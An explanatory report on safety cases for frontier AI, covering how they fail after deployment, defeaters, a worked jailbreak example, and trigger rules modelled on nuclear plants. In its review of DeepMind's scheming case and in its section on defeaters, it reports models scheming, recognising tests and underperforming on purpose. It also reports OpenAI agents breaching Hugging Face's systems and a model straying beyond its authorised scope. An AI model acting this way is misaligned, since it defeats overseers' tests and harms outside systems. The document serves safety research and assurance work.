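# Contingency plans for AI safety cases that fail after deployment

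## Safety cases and the decision to deploy

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated way. The company that built the system normally writes it for the board of directors, the regulator or sometimes the buyer who must decide whether to deploy the system. The method began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and later spread to aviation, railways, petrochemical plants and self-driving cars.

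Since 2024, researchers have been adapting safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the later writing builds on *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, noted in November 2024 that Google DeepMind proposed to use safety cases for future systems and that safety-case methods had inspired a revision of Anthropic's policy. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also acknowledge that critics in engineering accuse safety cases of creating false assurance.

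### The parts of a safety case

The top-level claim of a safety case is that the risk from the system is acceptable. This claim rests on sub-claims that, if all true, make it true. The sub-claims rest on evidence such as test results, expert judgements and forecasts. A safety case also has a scope, the range of conditions under which the argument holds. The scope specifies the model version, its safeguards, who can use it, for how long, and what is assumed. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe and asks whether the argument overturns that presumption. Test results or a checklist of good practice alone are not a safety case, because a developer can produce either without explaining why the system is safe enough.

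Buhl and colleagues illustrate the parts of a safety case with an invented model that anyone with a free online account can use. The top claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The sub-claims are that the model does not cross certain red lines, which are dangerous abilities. The evidence includes the developer's own test report, a forecast of later improvements, and a report by outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The assumptions allow for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. If the model improves beyond this margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

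It is hard to see what test could establish a figure like one in ten million for such a system, and the sketch does not claim to offer one. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broader claims or proxies, such as the claim that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability. A proxy is easier to test, but it can turn out to be false long before anyone is harmed, and someone then has to decide what the finding means for a model already in use.

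### Three kinds of argument

The simplest argument, inability, is that the model could not cause serious harm even if someone tried to make it do so. For example, if a model fails at the hardest steps of a biological weapons project even when specialists try to get the best possible performance from it, the developer can argue that a malicious user would gain little from it.

In a second kind of argument, the developer accepts that the model has a dangerous ability and relies on safeguards, which are measures that reduce the chance of harm. For example, a model might be able to find serious weaknesses in computer networks. The developer trains it to refuse requests for attacks, adds a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers), and hires red-teamers, who fail to get useful help out of it. The safety case then depends on how well these safeguards work. Buhl and colleagues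 call this a control argument, and they include safeguards against both misuse and harm that the model itself might initiate.

In the trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause harm but reliably will not. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, might have permission to delete a company's files. If nothing blocks a destructive deletion, the developer has to argue from the agent's training and its behaviour across many tests that it will not attempt one. Buhl and colleagues also list a deference argument, in which other AI systems vouch for the model, so the question becomes whether those systems can be trusted.

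Developers know best how to support inability arguments, which claim that a model is too weak to do serious damage, but even these are at an early stage. AISI published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks in 2024. Feakins and colleagues object that one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, cites evidence directly without arguing why that evidence is sufficient. More importantly, inability arguments stop holding as models improve. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the level of cyber ability that OpenAI's policy labels Critical. OpenAI could no longer assume that Astra was too weak to do serious damage, and it tightened its monitoring and the isolation of the computers on which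 it trained and tested the model.

Trustworthiness is the hardest of the three to show, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. OpenAI wrote in its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (roughly, a model's disposition to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm, so during research it depends on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments with no live connection to the internet. It added that alignment matters more as a model gains wider access. The safety case therefore depends more on the model's own good conduct after release, when misjudging that conduct does more harm.

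### Thresholds and frameworks

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when they can no longer argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of serious harm. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards, such as the level at which a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. This policy, called a safety framework, sets out the thresholds, the safeguards and the rules for decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that measures AI capabilities, found the same basic design in three early frameworks. Each called for tests during training, before deployment and after it, and set conditions under which the company would halt development or deployment if its safeguards fell short. Some later frameworks also refer to legislation, such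 as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which cites Californian and European Union law for the models and risks it covers.

A company's safety framework applies to all of its frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one model in one setting. The two are easy to confuse because a safety case often consists largely of showing that the model stays below the framework's thresholds or has the safeguards it prescribes. Buhl and colleagues say the safety case must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the threshold is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way. Otherwise, a developer could follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model because it had set the wrong threshold.

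### How a model reaches its users

Developers have much more control over a model in some kinds of deployment than in others. Most frontier models run on the developer's own service, which people use through an app or an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can monitor this traffic and can change or switch off the model for everyone at once. Cloud companies also sell access to models on their own platforms. There, the developer depends on the cloud company to carry out part of any change and may see less of what users do.

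Some developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Nobody can recall those copies. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such models are difficult to control once released, and it listed weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in British arrangements for AI safety. A safety case for published weights must hold without assuming that the developer can fix the model later, and it can rely only a little on safeguards that users can remove.

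The remaining arrangement is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that developed it. The model already does practical work there, sometimes with access to valuable systems, though this can look like a stage before deployment proper. OpenAI treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Models can harm outsiders even at the research stage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal deployments in which models use tools.

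### Why approval does not settle the matter

A decision to deploy rests on what the developer knows about the model at the time. Much changes afterwards, even if the model's weights stay the same.

People's skill at drawing out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation, is one of the things that change. It can greatly affect results in AISI's cyber tests. The institute estimates how long a task a model can complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, and it normally limits the model to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in May 2026 two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's limited set, even under the cap. Without the cap, success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate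 a reliable estimate. Whether a model fails a task therefore depends partly on the token budget, and a user with more money or patience than the testers may get the same model to succeed.

The same report shows how quickly a careful forecast in this field can go out of date, which matters for any safety case that relies on one. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these task lengths were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the two models then beat that trend as well. These figures compare successive models, so they do not by themselves undermine the safety case for an older model already in use.

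Developers also add tools to models they have already approved. For example, a company may connect a chat assistant to a web browser, a code interpreter or a customer's files. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026 which argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. Such evidence can be nearly worthless for an agent, even if it was accurate for a chat assistant using the same model. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the scope to state in advance which changes to the system, or to who has access, would require an updated case.

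A deployed model also faces its users, who far outnumber any team of testers and have no deadline. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported in January 2026 that AISI had made 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 22 models, and that every model was vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that defeat safeguards. The total gives little indication of how serious each success was or how much effort the worst ones took. Still, it would be rash for a safety case to assume that nobody will ever get past the safeguards.

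Finally, conditions outside the model can change after release. AISI cautioned that its results do not show how models would perform against well-defended company networks. Any claim about the damage a model could do therefore depends partly on other people's defences, which may improve or weaken after release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may need to respond if another developer releases a high-risk system, and it commits OpenAI to reassessing its safeguards when new evidence emerges.

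In older industries, a safety case accompanies a system from design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues criticize the literature on frontier AI for concentrating on the moment of deployment. This is a fair description of the literature's emphasis, but it applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who call the safety case a living document. They advise developers to track after release whether its claims still hold, and to name events, such as a new jailbreak, that would prompt an update. Updating the document is easier than responding when the updated argument no longer supports the top claim, because the developer then has a model in use that it cannot show to be safe enough.

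By late 2026 OpenAI had begun to plan for safety cases that fail, at first only for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from another team writes a dissenting report, each senior reviewer has a veto, and a plan to pause all related training takes effect at once if a new problem might invalidate the safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment. On 18 November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases as one of several new processes.

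It may be some time before safety cases deserve the confidence their name suggests. AISI said in February 2025 that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Its newest statement, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, says that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. In it, AISI offers to help with shared standards but says it does not want to impose requirements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that British law does not require safety evidence before release and gives no adequate power to restrict or halt a deployment.

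A developer that releases a frontier model is therefore relying on an argument that may well fail while people are using the model, and it will control much of the response. If it starts planning only when it learns of the failure, it will have incomplete facts and customers who depend on the model. What should it write down before release in case the argument later fails?

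## What it means for a safety case to be invalidated

The developer should first write down what will count as failure. A safety case is invalidated when it loses its support because a claim, a piece of evidence, an assumption or a step of reasoning no longer holds. This can happen without any change to the model, and the model may still be safe, just as a bridge may stand for decades after someone finds a mistake in the engineer's calculations. But the developer relied on the safety case to justify releasing the model, so without it the reviewer again presumes that the system is unsafe.

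A single flaw does not always have this effect. If a developer has two independent tests, and either would be enough to support a claim, it can lose one and keep the claim. Without such a backup, small doubts add up quickly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of a safety case about cyberattacks in which seven components must all hold. If the components are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of confidence in each one, so a developer would need 99.3% confidence in every component to be 95% confident in the conclusion. If confidence in just one component fell to 70%, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 67%. The paper notes that a case with several separate arguments for the same claim might do better.

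### Four routes to invalidation

A claim in the safety case can turn out to be false. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot find serious weaknesses in widely used software, and a customer might then use the model to find one. A threshold breach, the finding that a model has reached a capability threshold without the safeguards required at that threshold, usually takes this form.

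Evidence can also lose its value, even though the claim may still be true. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether a result is correct. The testers had checked their oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, even slightly, the check doesn't show how well the oracle works for the new ones. A test can also mislead because the model recognised it and held back, and a poor score is then weak evidence of what the model could do for a user.

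An assumption in a safety case can become false after release, for example when the developer adds a tool or gives a new group of users access, or when someone steals the weights and runs the model without its classifier. The original tests were then run under conditions that no longer apply.

Finally, the reasoning can be faulty even if every fact in the case is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a reliability claim based on a report that a system passed a certain number of tests. The conclusion follows only if the system passed them consecutively, because almost any system will eventually pass that many if nobody counts the failures. Barrett and colleagues list a subtler fault, in which a word such as "uplift" (the extra help that a model gives an attacker) has a stricter meaning in the main claim than in the claims that support it.

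The way a safety case was invalidated affects how far back the problem goes. If an assumption lapsed in March because the model gained a new tool, the developer had good grounds for its decision until then and may be able to restore them by removing the tool. If the reasoning was faulty, deployment has lacked proper support since the day it was approved, and any other safety case that uses the same reasoning has the same problem. If the evidence has been discredited, the developer may only need to run a better test, but it has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime.

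The routes to invalidation can overlap. A new jailbreak may falsify a claim about how well the safeguards work and also mean that an assumption about attackers' skill no longer holds. A developer can record both, since either is enough to invalidate the case.

### Defeaters

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method requires developers to search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards, and to record what they find. The developer must then defeat each one, either by showing through closer analysis that the doubt is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument to remove it.

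The standard for success is indefeasibility, which means that the developer has dealt with every doubt it identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Minor doubts can remain if the developer has examined and consciously accepted them. Raising an accepted doubt again after release does not invalidate the case, but a new doubt might, as might an old one that has become more serious.

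The vocabulary is not quite settled. Bloomfield and Rushby use "rebutting defeater" for evidence that contradicts a claim and "undercutting defeater" for a reason to think the evidence is too weak for the confidence placed in it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) instead calls doubts about evidence "undermining" and reserves "undercutting" for flaws in an inference. Neither scheme has a separate name for a lapsed assumption. In Assurance 2.0, an assumption is another claim alongside the main ones, and it needs its own evidence.

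Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a way to think about how much a piece of evidence is worth. It is not enough that the evidence fits the claim. It must fit the claim better than it fits the opposite. One measure compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without a dangerous ability would fail a test 95% of the time, and a model with the ability would fail 10% of the time. A failure then scores 0.81, close to the maximum of 1. If a capable model would instead recognise the test and fail on purpose, raising its failure rate to 90%, the score drops to about 0.03. The same test result is then almost worthless as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into the formula, and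 prefer rough judgements of low, medium and high.

Barrett and colleagues describe how a defeater affects the rest of the argument under the rules of Assurance 2.0. If investigation confirms an exact defeater, the claim it targets becomes false. If investigation confirms an exploratory defeater, the claim is left unsupported. If investigation cannot settle whether a defeater holds, the claim also stays unsupported, and so does every claim above it. An open question about one test can therefore remove the support for the top claim, that the whole system is safe enough.

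Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely various defeaters were to be valid by asking 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, over several rounds. The estimates were 67% for the defeater that developers have incentives not to shut a model down and 19% for the defeater that models scheme their way past fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar answers. This is weak evidence because copies of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots, although the method was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus on the questions chosen for the comparison.

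*Defeater Cards* (2026) makes a more practical suggestion, which is to keep a standard record of each defeater that includes the reason for raising or dismissing the doubt and the assumption behind that judgement. For example, a developer might dismiss the worry that its model could attack company networks because the model has no internet access. If the developer records that reason, whoever later gives the model a browser can see that the worry applies again.

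### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Few outsiders have been able to examine a real safety case for a frontier model. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) looks for weaknesses in it using Assurance 2.0, a method that co-author Robin Bloomfield helped create.

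DeepMind's case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's intentions. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and its circumstances). DeepMind cited tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly and concluded that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

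Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so the group would not settle too early on a shared opinion. The team then drew up its own model of the system, mapped ways the system could cause severe harm, and went through the argument claim by claim. It also wrote three countercases, structured arguments that the safety case fails.

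The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already acknowledged. Several concerned the scope of the case. DeepMind had not defined severe harm. Its top claim covered any kind of harm from a misaligned model, but the supporting argument dealt only with scheming. The case applied to internal deployment, but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

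The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, citing two incidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss falls well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they count more against the broad wording of DeepMind's top claim than against the narrower argument about scheming.

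The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show great stealth on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. This distinction applies to many safety cases. DeepMind had mostly tested the base model on its own, whereas a deployed model also has tools, memory and instructions that may supply what it lacks. DeepMind had also offered no proof that the model was not deliberately underperforming. The reviewers added that such tests will be useful only for a limited time, because a sufficiently stealthy model would defeat tests meant to detect stealth.

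DeepMind expected its argument to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months, but it did not tie this limit to anything measurable. This worried the reviewers because a developer is always trying to improve planning and awareness of context. These abilities make a model more useful, but they also weaken a safety case that depends on the model lacking them. The reviewers recommended that every case specify the model version, setting and abilities for which it holds, and the changes that would invalidate it.

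The review also has limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, which is a sensible way to counter a developer's bias but guarantees a critical tone. They held what may have been a research paper to the standard of a deployment decision. They showed that DeepMind's argument did not adequately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm. For a model in use, this would be enough to invalidate the safety case, even though the reviewers did not show that the model could cause such harm.

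### A worked example

This example is invented, and its numbers are much tidier than a real developer's would be. A company offers a model that could help people carry out serious attacks, and relies on safeguards to prevent this. Its safety case allows at most 0.5 expected serious harms a year. It assumes that people make 2,000 serious attempts at misuse each year, that 0.1% of these get past the safeguards, and that 10% of those lead to serious harm. The expected number of serious harms is therefore 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year, less than half the limit.

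Then someone discovers a new jailbreak, and the share of attempts that get past the safeguards rises to 5%. If nothing else changes, the expected number of harms is now 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 10 a year, or 20 times the ceiling.

| Share of attempts that pass | Attempts that pass per year | Expected harms per year | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.2 | Below it |
| 0.25% | 5 | 0.5 | Exactly at it |
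| 1% | 20 | 2 | 4 times |
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 20 times |

The safety case would still have held if the pass rate were two and a half times what the company assumed, but the new rate is fifty times what it assumed. The claim about the safeguards is false, which makes the top claim false too. At the new rate, the company uses up its yearly allowance in about 18 days.

Now suppose there is no jailbreak, but the company learns that its red-teamers tested a stricter version of the classifier than the one it released. Their tests no longer support the 0.1% figure. The true rate might be 0.1% or 5%, so the company doesn't know whether it has exceeded its ceiling. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the claim about the safeguards is unsupported, and so is the top claim. The safety case is invalid in this version too, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

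New tests could settle the question, but perhaps not quickly. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.25%, the company would need about 1,200 realistic attempts without a single success. Even if the true rate were 0.1%, as the company originally believed, there would be roughly a 70% chance that at least one of those attempts would succeed, and the company would then need a larger test. It would also have to argue that its testers attack the model much as real attackers do.

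A company in this position should treat the missing evidence as a failure of the case and start its planned response. It will be tempted to leave the model alone because it has no bad news to report, but if that were acceptable, it could protect its plans by not finding out the true pass rate, which would be less safe for everyone else. A known pass rate of 5% does justify more drastic action than an unknown one. While the rate is unknown, the company may reasonably accept tighter limits for a short time as it repeats the tests.

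### Incidents, thresholds and cancelled releases

A harmful incident and invalidation can each occur without the other. If the invented company really does face 0.2 expected harms a year, and the harms occur independently, there is about an 18% chance of at least one in any given year, so one serious harm is compatible with a sound safety case. The company should still investigate it, because the harm may have come about in a way the case doesn't cover. Even with the jailbreak in circulation and 10 expected harms a year, there is about a 43% chance that a month will pass without any, so a company that waits for someone to get hurt may leave its users and the public exposed for weeks.

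A safety case can also fall short because the company changes its threshold. If the company lowers its ceiling from 0.5 to 0.1 because its board has become more cautious, the original estimate of 0.2 no longer meets the standard. The company has to respond, but it has learned nothing new about the model. If it instead lowered the ceiling because new research showed that each harm would be far worse than it had thought, then part of its original reasoning about acceptable risk was wrong, and the old case is invalid. Raising the ceiling deserves particular suspicion, because the company could raise it to 15 after the jailbreak and make its safety case hold again on paper without making anyone safer.

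A developer may also decide not to release a model. According to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Departures from established practice

Whether developers will notice that a safety case has been invalidated depends partly on how they wrote it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI have drifted far from the method used in other industries. Researchers recommend safety cases for AI because other dangerous industries use them successfully. Feakins and colleagues reason that this success doesn't support AI safety cases that leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

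The main example Feakins and colleagues give of a missing technique is risk management throughout a system's life. Engineers in established industries first identify hazards, then decide how much risk is acceptable, choose a design that controls the risk, and record all this in the safety case. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe rests on many careful decisions made during its development, and only partly on the test aircraft not having crashed. AI developers, by contrast, tend to build a model first and then argue that it is safe because they could not find anything badly wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which the safety case merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

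The DeepMind review supports much of this criticism. Barrett and colleagues found no structured record of hazards, no numerical targets for reducing risk and no estimate of the risk that remained. These gaps matter when a case fails, because a developer that has never recorded which hazard each safeguard controls will struggle to work out which hazards are no longer controlled when a safeguard breaks.

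The criticism does not apply to everything written on the subject. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a numerical risk limit, and OpenAI's training guidelines address a stage that Feakins and colleagues say the literature neglects.

Established practice is also less uniform than the criticism implies. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal that reviewers read a "risk case", a document arguing that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They say that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby, from the same engineering tradition, recommend countercases for much the same purpose, and the DeepMind reviewers found them useful. The evidence for safety cases of any kind is thin, so a departure from tradition is not necessarily a mistake. The complaint about hazards and risk targets is the strongest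 part of the paper because it does not depend on tradition. A developer needs to know the hazards and risk targets to understand what it has lost when part of the argument fails.

### Keeping a safety case current

A dynamic safety case is one that its owner updates with measurements from the system in use. Engineers developed the approach mainly for autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, and Cârlan and co-authors applied it to AI models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Its central tool is the safety performance indicator, a quantity measured during use that shows whether an assumption of the safety case still holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires these indicators.

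An indicator is useful only if it is linked to a particular part of the argument. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a safety case with a static part, which contains the arguments and the design of the safeguards, and a dynamic part, which contains the measurements. Each indicator is linked to the claims, assumptions, evidence or safeguards it bears on. In the invented example, the company could measure the share of serious attempts that get past its safeguards and link this number to the 0.1% claim. If the share rose above 0.25%, the company would know immediately which claim had failed and which top claim depended on it.

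Researchers disagree about how the violation of an indicator should affect the safety argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes one approach, in which each violation refutes the claim linked to that indicator. Another approach starts with the developer's original estimate and adjusts it as counts come in from real use, so confidence in the claim rises or falls gradually and the change carries through to the rest of the case.

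Gradual adjustment makes better use of small amounts of data, but it can react too slowly to a sudden change. Suppose the invented company based its 0.1% figure on 2 successes in 2,000 test attempts. After the jailbreak appears, 5 of the next 100 real attempts succeed. If the company adds the counts together, it gets 7 successes in 2,100 attempts, a rate of 0.33%. The estimate of expected harm rises to about 0.67 a year, just above the ceiling, when the real figure is now 10. The old tests lower the average even though attackers can now get past the safeguards that were tested. With a strict rule, the company avoids this delay but may declare a sound case invalid because of a few unlucky events.

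Either method fails if the measurements are wrong. If a jailbreak gets past the classifier, the company may also fail to count the successful attempts, so the indicator looks excellent while the safeguards are failing. *A Subjective Logic-based method* mentions a partial remedy, which is to add monitors that check whether the indicators are reliable. For instance, the company might have people examine a random sample of conversations that the classifier passed.

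Some of the checking can be automatic. *ACCESS* (2024), which sets out a way of building safety-critical systems around their assurance cases, includes a program that continually checks whether parts of the case still hold. The program does not take control of the system, but the system can use its reports to return to a safe state. For a robot, this might mean coming to a halt. A widely used AI model has no such obvious safe state, since hospitals or software companies may depend on it and a sudden stop could itself cause harm. *Towards an Argument Pattern* notes that the foundational research on continuous updating did not explain how to link violations to the safety case or how to respond to them. A developer therefore has to choose its indicators, limits and deadlines in advance, and agree on what it will do when a reading crosses a limit.

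## Triggers and the actions tied to them

A trigger is an observable condition that starts a response agreed in advance. Setting a trigger lets a company make a hard decision while it still has time to think. If a company tracks an indicator but nobody has written down which value requires action, it can watch the number get worse for months without acting.

Frontier developers' capability thresholds are an early form of rules that tie triggers to actions. However, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that thresholds for cyber risks can be hard to set and evaluate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Without a number, people can argue about whether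 the model has crossed the threshold when they should be responding.

### Turning an assumption into a trigger

The hypothetical company assumed that 0.1% of serious misuse attempts get past its safeguards, and its safety case fails if more than 0.25% do. To turn this assumption into a trigger, the company needs a measurable indicator, so its red-teamers make 100 fresh attempts every week and count how many succeed. It can't rely on counting users' successful attacks, because it expects only two a year and may not notice them.

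The company then chooses two levels. At the lower one, the alert level, it looks for a problem. At the breach level, it treats the claim as false and starts its main response. Suppose it sets the alert level at one success and the breach level at two. If the safeguards work as assumed, there will be at least one success in about 10% of weeks, or roughly five false alerts a year. This is tolerable if each one takes a few engineers a day. The test will falsely reach the breach level in about 0.5% of weeks, or once every four years. If a jailbreak raises the pass rate to 5%, the weekly test will reach the breach level 96% of the time, provided the red-teamers know about the jailbreak.

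When a quantity changes gradually, the company can calculate how far below the breach level to set the alert level. Suppose a model's score on a test of dangerous ability could rise by five points a month as users build better tools around it, and stronger safeguards take two months to install. The alert level should then be at least ten points below the breach level. A jailbreak may give no such warning because the pass rate can jump overnight, so the company has to rely on detecting it quickly.

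Finally, the company names an action, a deadline and a person who may order the action. "Limit this feature to vetted customers within three days of the test result" is much harder to misread than "Review the matter promptly," which two managers could interpret differently and both claim to have followed.

Some triggers require no measurement, such as a company's own change to how people can use its model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for responding to dangerous models after release, describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts users can send per hour. Agents that previously stalled after a few minutes now work well, and some users use them for espionage and political destabilisation. The company learns of the political campaign from journalists. It has a plan for this type of problem and restores the old limit, but it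 could have acted earlier if it had treated raising the limit as a trigger for new tests.

### Limiting conditions in nuclear power

American nuclear plants have long used rules that pair a condition with an action and a deadline. *Technical specifications*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a plant's operating licence to include specifications derived from its safety analysis, which does much the same job as a safety case. A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of performance at which the plant can run safely. The specifications must include one for any quantity, such as pressure, that the analysis of an accident assumes starts within a certain range. If the plant falls below a limiting condition, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the specifications permit.

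The same regulation requires operators to set automatic protective devices to correct an abnormal situation before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. If the reactor exceeds the limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees.

One real entry concerns containment spray, which cools the building around a reactor after an accident. The plant has more than one set of spray equipment, and each set is called a train. An NRC notice about the standard specifications for plants designed by Combustion Engineering gives the time allowed when one train is out of order. In outline, the rule is:

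| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| One containment spray train cannot do its job | Restore the train | 72 hours |

The notice also covers a proposal to extend the completion time to seven days. NRC staff prepared a model application and a model safety evaluation for it. An operator that wants more time can therefore apply before anything breaks, when it is under less pressure to conclude that a longer delay would be safe.

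No list of conditions covers everything. One reactor's specifications, held by the NRC, include a default rule for circumstances beyond those they address. The operator must bring the unit to hot shutdown within eight hours and to cold shutdown within the next 30 hours, unless it can correct the problem in the time allowed. The time allowed for corrective measures starts at initial discovery. An AI developer needs a similar default because it may face a failure it didn't imagine.

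Under the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, equipment is operable only if the instruments, controls, power and other support it needs also work. By this standard, an AI company couldn't count a classifier as a working safeguard if the system that logs what it blocks had stopped working. The rules also have to be clear enough to apply. In the training text *Technical Specification Organization*, the NRC expects trainees to work out which sections of the specifications apply to a given set of plant conditions.

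The invented company could write its own rules in the same format:

| Condition | Required action | Completion time, from discovery |
|---|---|---|
| One of 100 test attempts succeeds | Reproduce the success and make 100 new attempts | 1 day |
| Two or more succeed | Limit the affected feature to vetted customers | 3 days |
| The attack still works after the restriction | Withdraw the model | 4 days |
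| The weekly test does not take place | Run it, or restrict the feature as if two attempts had succeeded | 1 day |

The last row removes an incentive to skip a test that might bring bad news.

### Indicators for autonomous vehicles, and the limits of both models

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators for autonomous vehicles. Unlike ordinary performance measures, such as how smoothly a car brakes, each indicator has a limit tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its cars come too close to a pedestrian in no more than one in a million encounters. If the cars do so more often, the claim is false even if they have never hit anyone, so the manufacturer can respond without waiting for a crash. UL 4600 leaves the choice of limits largely to the manufacturer, which must justify them.

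AI developers can copy the format of these rules, but their safeguards rarely have the clear redundancy that makes the rules work so well. The 72 hours allowed for a broken spray train are reasonable because other equipment can still cool the building. According to an NRC letter to reactor operators, limiting conditions generally preserve enough redundancy for the plant to withstand a single failure. In an AI system, one jailbreak may get past both a model's refusal training and its classifier, and the developer may not know which of its other safeguards still work. The developer therefore can't assume that three days of normal service are safe.

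A published jailbreak attracts people who want to use it, so the number of attempts may rise along with the share that succeed. If both rise, the invented company's figure of 2,000 attempts a year would be too low at a time when each attempt is more likely to work. The pump and car examples lack this link, since a broken pump doesn't make a pipe more likely to burst and pedestrians don't search a car's software for flaws to exploit.

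Reactors and cars have instruments that measure the relevant quantities directly. An AI developer sees prompts and answers, but the harm usually happens elsewhere, perhaps months later. If the developer has published the model's weights, it may not see the prompts or answers either.

### Where signals come from

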